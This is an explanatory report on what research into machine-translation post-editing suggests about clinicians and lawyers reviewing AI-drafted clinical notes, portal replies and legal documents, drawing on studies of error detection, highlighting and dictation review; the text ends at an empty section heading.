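# Machine Translation Post-Editing and the Editing of AI Drafts in Medicine and Law: What Transfers and What Does Not

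## What post-editing is, and what clinicians and lawyers now edit

In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation to produce a finished text. Translators have done this work for decades, and researchers have timed them, logged their keystrokes and counted the errors they left. More recently, doctors, nurses and lawyers have begun doing work that looks similar. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text) drafts a clinical note, an answer to a patient or a court brief. A professional then reads the draft, changes it and takes responsibility for the result.

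Research on editing AI drafts in medicine and law is new, so the findings from translation are an obvious guide. How far they apply depends on what the reviewer can check the draft against, how many different versions would be acceptable, how long the draft is, and how strongly its wording influences the reviewer, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

### The translator's task

ISO 18587, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for post-editing, describes a process involving three texts: the source text, the machine output and the final translation (ISO, 2017). The translation must match the source in meaning, so an editor can settle most questions about what belongs in it by checking the source. Anything the engine made up is a fabrication, and anything in the source with no counterpart in the draft is an omission.

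Translation software divides the source text into segments. A segment is usually a sentence, though ISO's definition also includes headings, phrases and single characters. The software shows the segments in a table, with each source segment on the left and its translation beside it on the right. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used this two-column layout in the editor built for its experiment with professional translators because it is standard in the industry.

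The layout comes more from engineering than from any study of how people read. Läubli, Simianer and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance*, looked for a published reason why manufacturers split texts into sentences and found none. They point out that translation engines and translation memories (stores of earlier translations) mostly worked one sentence at a time, which made the sentence a natural unit for the screen. Translators complain about the layout. It can put a pronoun in a different box from the noun it refers to, and several translators interviewed for the paper wanted to see what the finished page would look like. Some avoid the table, and in a 2017 survey cited in the paper, 38% of professional translators did post-editing in Microsoft Word.

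The table makes checking much easier, though. Each row is an alignment, meaning a known link between a passage of the draft and the passage that supports it, so a post-editor who doubts a sentence does not have to search for its origin.

How thorough post-editing should be depends on what the client needs. ISO distinguishes full post-editing, which aims to produce a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only to produce a text that readers can understand. A company might order light post-editing for an internal email thread and full post-editing for a user manual. Clinical notes and court briefs have no recognized light level, because the person who signs one is responsible for all of it.

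According to Crossley's *ISO 18587*, the experts revising the standard wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to cover language models, but concluded that ISO's rules did not allow a new title for an existing standard. But the draft that the German standards body, DIN (2026), opened for public comment in September 2026 has the new title.

### From statistical engines to language models

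*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026) traces the technology back to rule-based systems of the early 1970s, which applied dictionaries and grammar rules. Statistical engines, which arrived in the 1990s, chose wording by how often it appeared in large collections of existing translations. Their output was often visibly clumsy, with words in the wrong order or endings that did not agree. Neural engines, which *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) dates to 2016, use a trained network to produce the sentence as a whole, and their output reads much more smoothly. Generative AI tools followed in 2022.

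For some language pairs statistical output was already good enough to bring post-editing into everyday work, while others had to wait for neural engines, according to *The status of post-editing in the language industry*. In a 2014 survey that it cites, about 39% of respondents used machine translation in their workflow. By the time of the European Language Industry Survey of 2025, language companies were using it in half of their projects, and generative AI entered the same tally at 34%, as ELIS (2025) reported. (The 2014 survey counted respondents and the later one counted projects, so the two figures do not make a trend.)

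In a British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, post-editing made up 23.5% of translators' work on average, although close to a fifth of them said it was more than half. Bowker and Rodrigues's own respondents in Quebec mostly agreed that their work was moving toward post-editing.

Language models are now used in translation either to translate the source text directly or to correct the output of an older engine. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) calls the second use "AI post-editing", a confusing name because ISO defines a post-editor as a person. Nunziatini and Speroni, who work at the translation company Welocalize, had 60 professional translators judge a sample of 6,618 segments. Google Translate output corrected by a language model ranked first or tied for first in 57% of judgments, compared with 41% for direct translation by the same model and 38% for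 DeepL, a commercial neural engine. The comparison was uneven by design, since the language model had style guides and sample translations and DeepL had neither.

A draft can already mix machine and human translation when a translator opens it. In the typical production job they describe, an engine had translated 45% of the segments, another 19% were near matches from a translation memory, and the rest were exact matches that human translators had already approved.

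### Counting what the editor does

The edit rate is the share of a draft that the reviewer changed, measured in words or characters. Translation researchers mostly use HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), which divides the number of word edits by the length of the corrected text. Edit rates don't measure whether the changes were good, which someone has to judge by checking each change against the source text.

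Minder and colleagues classified how two groups of people edited 24 titles and abstracts of scientific papers that commercial engines had translated from English into French. Their scheme starts from whether the machine's wording was right or wrong. A corrective edit fixes wrong wording. A preferential edit replaces acceptable wording with something equally acceptable, which takes time and raises the edit rate without removing an error. If the editor misses an error, or changes the passage but leaves it wrong, the finished text contains a retained error. An editor can also introduce an error into a correct passage.

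Preferential edits made up 20% of the annotated passages for one group of editors, specialists in language technology, and 11% for the other, a mix of translators, linguists and translation students.

An edit rate combines corrective and preferential edits. A more serious problem is that it counts a sentence the editor left alone because it was correct the same as one where the editor missed an error.

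### The drafts that clinicians and lawyers edit

Other researchers borrowed the word "post-editing" before language models were in wide use. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) applied it to summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, reasoning that summarizing has much in common with translating. They also describe a 2021 study by Moramarco and colleagues in which three physicians post-edited clinical notes.

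Unlike a translation, which has to carry over everything in the source text, a summary has to leave most of it out, and two good summaries may leave out different things. Many of the drafts discussed below are summaries, and some have no single source text. Reviewers work from reference material, which in this report means anything a person can check a draft against, such as a recording, a patient's chart, a court decision, or memory.

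An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. The note sets out what the patient reported, what the clinician found and what they both agreed to do next. The clinician who saw the patient edits and signs the note, which then becomes part of the medical record that other clinicians rely on. The clinician is therefore editing an account of events they took part in, which a translator almost never does.

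The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a hospital stay. A model drafts it from the patient's chart, which after a long admission can contain hundreds of entries by dozens of people. A junior doctor often edits the draft, and the physician responsible for the patient signs it. Both may have been absent for most of the events it describes.

A portal reply is a clinician's written answer to a message a patient sent through an online health record. The model drafts the reply from the message and usually some of the chart. The reply is short and has no formal signature, but it goes out under the name of the doctor or nurse who sends it.

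A legal memo answers a legal question for a colleague or client and cites the statutes and court decisions behind the answer. Typically a junior lawyer prepares and signs it, and a more senior lawyer decides how far to rely on it. The memo stays inside the firm or goes to the client, so no judge or opponent tests it.

A court brief is a written argument to a judge. The lawyer handling the case signs it, and in American federal civil cases the signature certifies that the signer made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The opposing lawyer will also read it and has an incentive to find mistakes.

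Contracts are an exception because lawyers draft and edit them, usually starting from a template or an earlier deal, but the parties sign them. The client is therefore bound by wording that somebody else checked, and an error may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute.

A translator who edits for an agency does not normally sign anything. Under the ISO standard, a project manager confirms that the job meets its specifications before the text goes to the client.

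### Six predictions

Translation research suggests six things about what will happen when clinicians and lawyers edit drafts like these.

1. Editing a draft is faster than writing the text from scratch. This is the main reason for buying the software, in hospitals as in translation agencies.
2. The final text stays close to the draft. The reviewer would have written something different alone, but once a passable sentence is on the screen it tends to survive.
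3. Reviewers miss fluent errors more often than awkward ones. A garbled phrase stops the eye. A wrong dose or a misstated court ruling in a well-made sentence may not.
4. Edited text is about as accurate as text written from scratch. Sarti and colleagues put this together with the first prediction when they sum up earlier research: post-editing makes translators more productive and preserves quality.
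5. The amount of editing shows how good the draft was. Minder and colleagues reason this way when they take a low HTER as a sign that the engines did well.
6. Marking suspect passages helps reviewers at most modestly. In translation, a second program estimates which words are likely to be wrong and highlights them. A scribe could do the same with a doubtful drug name, or legal software with a citation it cannot find.

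The second and fifth predictions interfere with each other. If a draft makes reviewers more likely to keep its wording, a low edit rate may reflect that influence rather than the draft's quality.

### Older engines, present-day reviewers

Most of the research behind these predictions used engines weaker than today's. ISO wrote in 2017 that no system produced output equal to a human translation. In January 2026, *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* cited several reports of language models approaching or surpassing human translators, at least on single sentences. Even recent experiments use older models. Sarti and colleagues, for example, used NLLB, an open translation model, partly because they needed to examine its internals and wanted others to be able to repeat the work.

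Some findings will therefore be out of date. According to Läubli and colleagues, Krings found in 1994 that post-editing took roughly as long as translating from scratch. That result reflected the translation engines of the time at least as much as the translators, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting how long a doctor will spend editing an AI-drafted note today.

Findings about reviewers are more likely to last, because researchers can give different people the same draft and compare their edits. In the study by Minder and colleagues, language-technology specialists and translators edited output from the same three engines. Errors left unedited made up 14% of the annotated passages among the specialists and 30% among the translators. The engines cannot explain that gap. A more likely explanation is that the specialists knew the subject, and the researchers had encouraged them to edit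 translations of their own papers. Only four translators took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a doctor editing the note of their own consultation seems more like the specialists than the translators.

Similarly, Sarti and colleagues found that the individual translator predicted editing speed better than the type of highlighting did. They sorted 24 translators into faster, average and slower groups after a warm-up task, and the order held through the later stages whichever type of highlighting a translator worked with. But all of them edited output from one engine over a few weeks, so the study does not show whether the order would hold with a different engine.

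Reviewers also adapt to the drafts they are given, and they have less reason to keep checking after a month without errors than when they find one on every page. As engines improve, more reviewers will go long periods without finding an error. Earlier studies measured the share of errors that translators missed in flawed drafts, so they could underestimate the share missed in drafts that are nearly clean.

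## How translators check a draft against its source, and what happens without one

Suppose an engine has translated a German hospital's instructions for surgery patients into English. According to the German text, patients should stop taking their blood thinner five days before surgery, but the English draft has three. A post-editor has to find this error in a document that may have several hundred other sentences.

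### Checking one segment

The post-editor repeats the same few steps for every row of the table.

1. Read the source segment and note what is in it. Here that is an instruction to stop, a drug, a number of days and the event to count back from.
2. Read the draft: "Stop taking your blood thinner three days before surgery." The English is clear and correct, so nothing needs changing on that account.
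3. Compare the two. The instruction, the drug and the surgery match, but the number of days doesn't.
4. Correct "three" to "five" and leave the rest alone. That is one word out of nine, an edit rate of 11%. (Changing "taking" to "using" would have given the same 11% and fixed nothing.)
5. Confirm the segment and move on. In most translation software this also saves the pair in the translation memory, so a wrong number that gets past the check can come back in a later job as a ready-made match.

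Without the German sentence, nobody would have much reason to doubt the draft. Doctors stop some blood thinners five days before an operation and others only two or three, so even a reader with medical training could find "three days" plausible.

In step 3, the post-editor compares the texts in both directions. They first check that everything in the German has a counterpart in the English. If the German also warned patients not to restart the drug until the surgeon agrees, and the engine dropped that warning, this check would reveal the omission. They also check that everything in the English has a source in the German, which a made-up sentence about aspirin would not. Either check can catch a wrong number.

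Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, studied this kind of checking at an insurance company. Ten in-house translators each received 150 consecutive segments in an aligned table and had 90 minutes, or 36 seconds a segment, to correct them and flag omissions, wrong terms and typographical problems. Three ran out of time. The researchers told them that a machine had translated everything, although half the segments came from professional translators. Comparing a draft with its source works the same way whoever wrote the draft, and across the three language pairs, the checkers flagged omissions about as often in human segments (19 of 631) as in machine segments (18 of 636).

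Those are the omissions the checkers noticed. To find out what post-editors miss, researchers have to plant errors, and Sarti and colleagues put 13 serious ones into the translations for their experiment. Six of their translators worked in an ordinary two-column layout with no highlighting, and together they caught 44% of the planted errors. Two of the six left a wrong number in place, five missed a pair of swapped numbers, and three missed that "no significant differences" had become "significant differences" in a sentence from a medical abstract. The correct text was in the next column every time, so an aligned source makes errors easy to find but doesn't ensure that translators find them.

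### Taking the source away

Translation companies have a reason to try editing machine output without the source, which researchers call monolingual post-editing. People who know only the target language are easier to find than translators, and a company could save a lot of money if they could repair the output just by reading it carefully. Krings and Koby's *Repairing Texts* challenged that idea with experiments in which translators post-edited texts with and without the source.

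*Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016) provides the most direct comparison. Twelve professional translators and twelve translation students worked from English into German on short newspaper and sociology texts. Each person translated two texts from scratch, post-edited two with the source and post-edited two without it. They had no time limit and could search the internet. Nitzke then counted surface errors, such as bad grammar or misspellings, which a reader can see in the German alone, and content errors, which a reader can find only by comparing the German with the English.

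| Task | Surface errors per text | Content errors per text |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 1.47 | 0.61 |
| Post-editing with the source | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| Post-editing without the source | 1.30 | 2.23 |

Without the source, editors left about as many surface errors as before but more than seven times as many content errors. Nearly all the content errors were wrong information, and few were omissions or additions. Translation experience made no measurable difference.

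Some of the resulting sentences were wrong but plausible. The English original of one text described China's close links with the government of Sudan, "which includes one minister charged with crimes against humanity". In one edited German version, the government had been invited to a ministerial meeting about crimes against humanity. Other errors could be suspected from the surrounding text. One text stated that hunter-gatherer societies rarely have tourist guides, where the English had "full-time leaders" (the German *Führer* can mean either). The phrase survived editing even though the text opened by explaining that hunter-gatherers are nomadic, which should have made tourist guides look odd.

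Nitzke points out that the engine was not responsible for all of this. Sometimes the machine output was garbled, and the editor gave it a clear but wrong meaning. Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013), in *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, give an example from a software support forum. A user had written "Thats what I was after", and the German machine version had no verb. Three of the four German volunteers left it unchanged. The fourth turned it into the German for "That's what I thought at least", which got full marks for fluency and comprehensibility and zero for fidelity to the source. Any German reader could see that the unedited version was faulty, but after the edit only someone with the English could spot the error.

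The same study gave its volunteers separate written guidelines for editing with and without the source. When they could see the source, they were to make sure that no information had been accidentally added or omitted. Without it, they could not check for this, so they were instead to make the text clearer and more fluent according to how they interpreted it.

Editors without a source also look fewer things up. Nitzke's participants researched an average of 1.4 words or phrases per text in the monolingual task, compared with 2.8 when they post-edited with the source and 5.3 when they translated from scratch. In about half of the monolingual sessions, they did no research. The monolingual sessions also produced by far the most content errors, so participants more likely did less research because they did not know what to look up. Nitzke instead concludes that the task requires less research.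 Some participants ran the German back through Google Translate to guess at the English original. This can help with a clumsy phrase, but it would not reveal a wrong number, which would come back unchanged.

Other experiments had similar results, with one partial exception. Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, had ten students at the University of Edinburgh edit English translations of Arabic and Chinese news stories. They could see the original on the screen but could not read the script. Judges accepted a sentence only if it was fluent and had the same meaning as a professional reference translation. They accepted 35% of the students' sentences from Arabic and 28% from Chinese. Other professional translations of the same stories scored only 61% and 66%, so the standard was harsh, and the gap between students and professionals is more informative than the scores.

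Names and numbers caused particular trouble. The engine had rendered the name Johndroe as "Strong zhuo", and the students changed it to "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo". They could not have worked out the original name from that, however carefully they read. Several also struggled with a rainfall figure for Mumbai, which should have been 243 millimeters. One of the professional translators, who could read the Chinese, wrote 243 centimeters.

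In *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi (2015) found that people who edited English-to-Finnish machine translations without the source worked out the correct meaning of about half the sentences.

The forum study is a partial exception. Among the German speakers, post-editing improved fidelity in 56% of segments with the source and 43% without it, as one would expect. Among the French speakers, it did so in 64% and 67%, so the source seemed to make no difference. The study was a pilot with eight volunteers, who edited different texts in the two conditions. Each language had a single scorer, who was not blind to the set-up. The volunteers also varied in how well they read English. One could see the sentence "Any ideas where I (or my wife) might have picked these fun things up?" but still wrote the German for "No idea where my wife got those things from". The French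 result may show only that a source doesn't help editors who can't understand it.

### What subject knowledge can make up for

Of the participants so far, only the forum users had special knowledge of the subject. Schwartz (2014), in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, gave machine translations of a French scientific paper to an editor who knew no French but specialised in the paper's subject, translating literature by machine. For each of 241 segments, the expert saw the output of three engines, wrote an English version and recorded how confident they were in it.

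The expert was confident about 209 segments and referred the other 32 to a colleague who knew French. A bilingual judge rated 202 of the 209 completely correct. That is far better than Koehn's students managed, although French is much easier to machine-translate than Chinese. Schwartz did not have the raw output rated, so nobody knows how much was correct before the expert edited it. The test also involved only one expert and one paper.

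Most of the seven failures were small. In one, the French sentence was about techniques that make it possible to produce translations of ever-increasing quality, and the expert's version was "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." That is good English and true, but it leaves out the quality of the translations, and an expert in machine translation had no reason to notice the omission.

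Subject knowledge helps an editor reject what is implausible and guess well at what is unclear. In the blood-thinner example, a pharmacist would certainly question "three months before surgery" but might well accept "three days", because that is medically reasonable for some drugs. The pharmacist can't know from expertise alone what the German hospital actually wrote.

These experiments are the closest to reviewing an AI draft with nothing to check it against, but the match is loose. Nitzke's and Koehn's editors had no source they could read and no knowledge of the events. A doctor usually remembers something about the patient, and a lawyer can look up a case, so both should do better than those editors did. But editors working with older engines could at least see from the broken sentences that something was wrong, and errors in language model output are rarely that visible.

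So we shouldn't expect a doctor to leave 2.23 content errors in a note, but the difference between the two columns of Nitzke's table is more likely to carry over. A reviewer can correct bad grammar from the draft alone, but needs the source to find the right number of days. A better engine will make fewer mistakes with that number, but when it makes one, a reviewer without the source will be in the same position as Nitzke's participants.

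### Legal and medical texts with the source in place

Killman and Rodríguez-Castro (2022), in *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, tested 26 translators on a difficult subject, law, in which they could see the source text throughout. Each received two English legal passages of about 250 words, a workplace drug and alcohol policy and an order to release someone from custody. They translated one into Spanish from scratch and post-edited Google Translate's version of the other. They could use any internet resource except machine translation.

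Post-edited texts scored better than translations from scratch, even though Google was still using a statistical engine. The researchers graded the texts by the rules of the American Translators Association's certification exam, which adds points for errors, so lower scores are better. Post-edited texts averaged 21.9 points and 14.5 errors, compared with 34.7 points and 22.9 errors for translations from scratch. For most of the texts, the grader did not know which method the translator had used. Post-editing also took less time, 56.6 minutes against 67.1, but that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

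Prediction 4 was that edited text is about as accurate as text written from scratch. In this study it was more accurate, in a field with a reputation for being hard to translate. The translators gave much of the credit to the engine's vocabulary. When the researchers asked which features of the output had been useful, 17 of the 26 translators chose terms, the most common answer.

The experiment shows that legal language is no great obstacle to post-editing, but it gives little evidence that lawyers can expect the same results from AI drafts, because the translators never had to check the legal content. Someone translating a release order has to decide whether the Spanish matches the English, not whether the court had the power to release the prisoner or cited the right statute. If the English order had contained the wrong date, a faithful Spanish version would have contained it too, and the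 grader would have marked it correct. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted order has to check the court's power, the statute and the date.

It also found a type of error that translators would not notice by comparing each segment with its source. Google had translated "company" as *compañía* in one place and *empresa* in others, and both are correct. Two of the fastest participants, who finished in under half an hour with passing scores, did not fix the inconsistency.

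In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional translators post-edited news articles and biomedical texts that a language model had translated from English into Dutch, with the source beside the draft throughout. They rated the biomedical texts as harder but typed less in them, 39 keystrokes per sentence compared with 54 for news, and spent less recorded time on each sentence. The finished biomedical texts scored 87 out of 100 and the news articles 84, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that medical writing is demanding for people but predictable for a translation engine, so the draft needs less correction.

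The study had no group translating from scratch, so it can't show whether post-editing improved the medical texts, as Killman and Rodríguez-Castro found it did for legal ones. Biomedical research texts also have little in common with a note about a particular patient. But the translators were able to post-edit the texts despite the medical vocabulary, and, as with the legal passages, they had a source and only had to match it.

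### Highlighting suspect words

If translators still miss more than half of the planted errors with the source beside them, highlighting the words most likely to be wrong might help. Prediction 6 was that highlighting would help only modestly.

Sarti and colleagues recruited 42 professionals. Six edited the main texts in advance, 24 edited the same texts during the experiment, and 12 graded the results. The 24 editors worked in four groups, each split evenly between translation into Italian and Dutch. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on passages that at least two of the three advance editors for that language had changed, which is about as good as highlighting could realistically get. The third group's highlights came from a program trained on human error annotations, and the fourth's were based on the translation engine's uncertainty about its words.

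No type of highlight made editors consistently faster. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the editors who had highlights were slower than they were later without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights. The researchers think the highlights in biomedical texts led editors to check terminology, while those in social media posts mostly marked style problems that were quick to fix.

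Highlights did help editors catch the planted errors, raising the share caught from 44% to between 60% and 63%, depending on the type of highlight. That is a worthwhile gain, but marking an error clearly does not guarantee its correction. The highlights based on the engine's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet editors who saw them left 40% uncorrected. In the sentence with the missing "no", two of six editors restored the meaning with this highlight, compared with three of six without highlights, though these numbers are tiny.

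The likely reason is that most of the highlights didn't lead to edits. Editors in the uncertainty group changed only 20% to 25% of the highlighted text, partly because a highlight covers a whole word even when only the ending is wrong. Several translators found the highlights distracting, and some said they ended up ignoring them and checking every sentence.

The graders' counts of ordinary errors show no consistent benefit either. In the Italian texts, editors without highlights left an average of 19 major errors. Those with the human-made highlights left 6, but those with the two automatic kinds left 28 and 42. In Dutch, editors with the uncertainty highlights did best and those with the human-made ones did worst. Each figure comes from three translators, so individual differences could easily account for much of the variation.

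Van Tellingen and colleagues found a larger effect on serious errors. They planted two in each of eight texts, and each translator edited two texts under each condition. Translators fixed 62% of the errors with no help, 91% with either of two kinds of highlight, and 84% with highlights plus suggested corrections. The paper also gives counts, apparently out of 128, that do not match these percentages, but the percentages fit the 32 errors per condition that the design implies. As in the earlier experiment, speed and overall quality stayed about the same.

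The two automatic tools had marked only 11 and 10 of the 16 planted errors, so the researchers added the missing highlights by hand. The 91% therefore applies to a tool that marks every serious error. If translators fixed 91% of marked errors and 62% of unmarked ones, they would fix about 80% overall with a tool that marked 10 or 11 of the 16. The figure could be lower, because people who get used to highlights may pay less attention to unmarked text.

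The translators' own impressions of these effects are unreliable. Five of the eight thought the highlights had made no difference to which errors they noticed. Six thought the suggested corrections had made them faster, but the logs show no average gain in speed. They accepted about half of the suggestions, and individual rates ranged from 27% to 77%.

Prediction 6 is right about speed and overall quality, where neither study found a reliable gain. It looks too pessimistic about serious errors, as long as the software marks them and doesn't mark too much else.

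In both experiments, though, the translators could settle any doubt by checking the source text in the next column. If software highlights "three" in the blood-thinner sentence, the translator glances at the German and types "five". Someone who has only the draft learns that the number is doubtful but still has to find out what it should be. Highlighting is also awkward for omissions, because if the draft leaves out a warning about restarting the drug, there are no words to mark.

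## What a clinician can check a draft against

A translator who doubts the number of days in the blood-thinner instruction can check the source text in the next column. What a clinician can check depends on the kind of draft. For dictation, there is a recording of the exact words. For an ambient scribe's note, the clinician has their memory of the conversation and, at least for a while, a recording of it. For a summary of a hospital course, there is the chart, which is often very long. For a portal reply, the clinician has the chart and their own medical knowledge, but often no text that contains the answer.

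### Dictation

Dictation is the closest clinical match to translation. A doctor speaks the note, software turns the speech into text, and an editor compares the text with the recording. Each phrase of the draft corresponds to a stretch of audio, in the same order, and there is usually little doubt about which words are right. If the doctor dictated "stop the blood thinner five days before surgery" and the software typed "three", the editor replays the sentence and types "five".

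*For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), and they are percentages of notes containing such errors, not percentages of errors. The researchers took 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health care organizations. They carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared the transcript with three versions of the note. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's later care, directly or through something like a billing mistake.

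| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a transcriptionist edited it | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

"Human review" here means two different jobs done by different people. Professional transcriptionists edited the text against the recording and cut the number of significant errors by 91%. Physicians then received a nearly clean text and about halved the number of remaining errors. Most of the improvement therefore came from the transcriptionists, whose work was closer to a post-editor's. The errors that reached the physicians were ones a professional had missed, so the smaller reduction doesn't show that they reviewed poorly. The 7.8% also doesn't show what a doctor achieves alone with raw software output, an arrangement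 that many hospitals were adopting at the time and that worried Zhou and colleagues.

Some of the surviving errors were easy to see. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they typed a blank surrounded by question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Highlighting helped translators catch serious errors, but some physicians signed notes in which the gaps were already clearly marked.

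Other errors that survived review read fluently. One doctor had dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. Across all the notes, the signed versions contained 2% as many nonsense phrases as the raw output (12 against 574), but 5% as many missing words (133 against 2,829) and 5% as many wrong numbers (10 against 214). Some errors in the signed notes may have been new, so these are not exact survival rates, but they fit prediction 3, that reviewers miss fluent errors more often than awkward ones.

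The signed notes had 0.3 errors per 100 words. An earlier study by the same group found 0.45 in typed notes. The two studies used different notes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that dictation with two reviewers and a recording can be about as accurate as typing, in line with prediction 4.

All these counts measure whether the note matched what the doctor dictated. If the doctor said "three" by mistake, a perfect transcript also has "three", and only the doctor is likely to catch the error. Doctors did more than proofread, adding information to 27% of the notes and deleting some from 17%.

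### A conversation and the memory of it

An ambient scribe also starts from a recording, but after speech recognition, a language model selects, arranges and phrases the content, so the note isn't a transcript.

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that most people stop this blood thinner three days before the operation, then looks at the patient's kidney results and says, "Let's make it five." The draft note lists three days. Both numbers are in the recording, and a search of the transcript for "blood thinner" would find the wrong one first. An outsider would have to follow the conversation to its end to correct the note, but the surgeon could do it from memory, having made the decision.

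In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) suspected that post-editing was rare in summarization partly because an editor would have to read the whole document to correct its summary, which could use up most of the time saved. They argued that consultation notes are different because the physician who edits the note also held the consultation.

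In their small experiment, three physicians at Babylon Health, a British healthcare company, each worked on three mock consultations. For each consultation, they listened to the recording, wrote the history and examination part of the note, and then edited three drafts of the same part. Two drafts came from summarization models, and the third was written by the doctor in the mock consultation. The researchers told the physicians that all three were machine-generated. The averages below, in minutes and seconds, come from the individual times in the paper.

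| Physician | Writing from scratch | Editing a model's draft | Editing the other doctor's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3:31 | 1:23 | 0:53 |
| B | 3:54 | 3:37 | 2:55 |
| C (two consultations) | 3:09 | 1:41 | 1:14 |

Editing a model's draft was faster than writing in 14 of the 16 cases with a recorded time. Physician A wrote short notes and changed a draft only when something was substantially wrong, while Physician B edited extensively and saved almost no time. Physician C has only two consultations in the table because one physician found a draft so frustrating that they pasted in their own note instead. The missing times would probably have made editing look worse.

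The experiment doesn't really test the argument about memory. The evaluators had not held the consultations, but they had just heard the recordings and written their own notes, so they could compare each draft with a finished note on the same consultation. A doctor in a clinic has no such note. The researchers acknowledge that writing first may have made the editing faster. They also don't report how many errors remained after editing, so the times don't show whether the edited notes were right.

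Even fresh memory may also be unreliable for numbers. The paper reproduces two notes, one by a doctor who took part in a mock consultation and one by an evaluator, that appear to describe the same patient. Both notes record pink urine and two days of burning pain in the lower abdomen. But the patient's last period was two weeks ago in one note and three weeks ago in the other, and the last intercourse was two days ago in one and four in the other. If the notes do come from one consultation, two doctors who had just listened to the patient disagreed on two numbers.

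Clinicians often don't edit drafts right away. In the dictation study, half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and one went unsigned for 146 days. Scribes are much faster than transcription services. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which a scribe drafted the note for a 15-minute visit in about a minute, so a clinician can in principle edit it before seeing the next patient. A clinician who leaves the notes until the evening will have to remember which of that day's patients had the kidney problem.

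A clinician whose memory has faded could check the draft against the recording, if it still exists. According to the same review, products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the only reference material that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

A stored transcript is only a partial substitute because it is also machine output. In one test described in the review, speech recognition software turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. Scribes also often mistranscribed or omitted sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's entire answer to a question. A clinician who checked the note against such a transcript would miss these errors because the note would repeat them.

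Moramarco's argument therefore holds best for a clinician who edits right after the visit. By the next day, having been there probably helps less, at least for checking doses, dates and numbers of days.

### When the record of the conversation is accurate

Even a perfect recording wouldn't be enough to determine everything that belongs in the note. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge, a commercial scribe, in outpatient visits. Half were in primary care and half in other specialties.

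Some of their edits corrected clear errors. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Another included chemotherapy orders for someone else, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. A reviewer can confirm such errors from a recording if they can tell who was speaking and about whom.

But only 17 of the 30 clinicians talked about protecting the accuracy of the record. More of them talked about making the note professional and quick to read (26), precise enough for their specialty (25), or compliant with billing and legal requirements (25). The interviewers had shown them examples of each kind of edit, so the numbers don't measure how often each kind happens. But they show that most of these clinicians saw a good deal of their editing as something other than fixing errors.

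Many of those edits change wording that the recording supports. A doctor asks about black stool, and the patient says no. The draft uses the words "black stool", but the clinician wants the medical term, as in "patient denies melena". One primary care clinician wanted a note to say that a patient's nerve damage was "likely due to" diabetes, not "due to" it, because there are always other possible causes. A neurosurgeon needed the note to show how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had already tried, since the insurer might otherwise refuse to approve an operation.

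Sometimes important information is never spoken, as when a patient points to a rash or a doctor examines a knee in silence. Several clinicians had started describing such things aloud ("It looks like there's a rash on your right arm") so that the scribe would pick them up. They were, in effect, improving the source text while it was being recorded. Guo and colleagues point out that this could make the visit worse for the patient if the doctor starts using medical jargon for the software.

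In the surgeon's case, suppose the draft correctly reads "stop the blood thinner five days before surgery". This matches the recording, but the next doctor may wonder why this patient needs five days when most need three, and change it to three. The note should include the kidney results that explain the difference. If the surgeon read them on the screen without saying them aloud, a check against the recording would not show that they were missing from the draft.

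Unlike a post-editor, the clinician has to decide what the next reader will need, how certain to sound and which parts of a conversation to leave out. The interviews cover one hospital system and one product, and mostly people who used the scribe heavily, so they may understate the problems of those who gave up on it. But the clinicians' reasons have little to do with that product, since even a scribe with better audio would lack information about what an insurer wants to see.

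### A chart that the reviewer has not read

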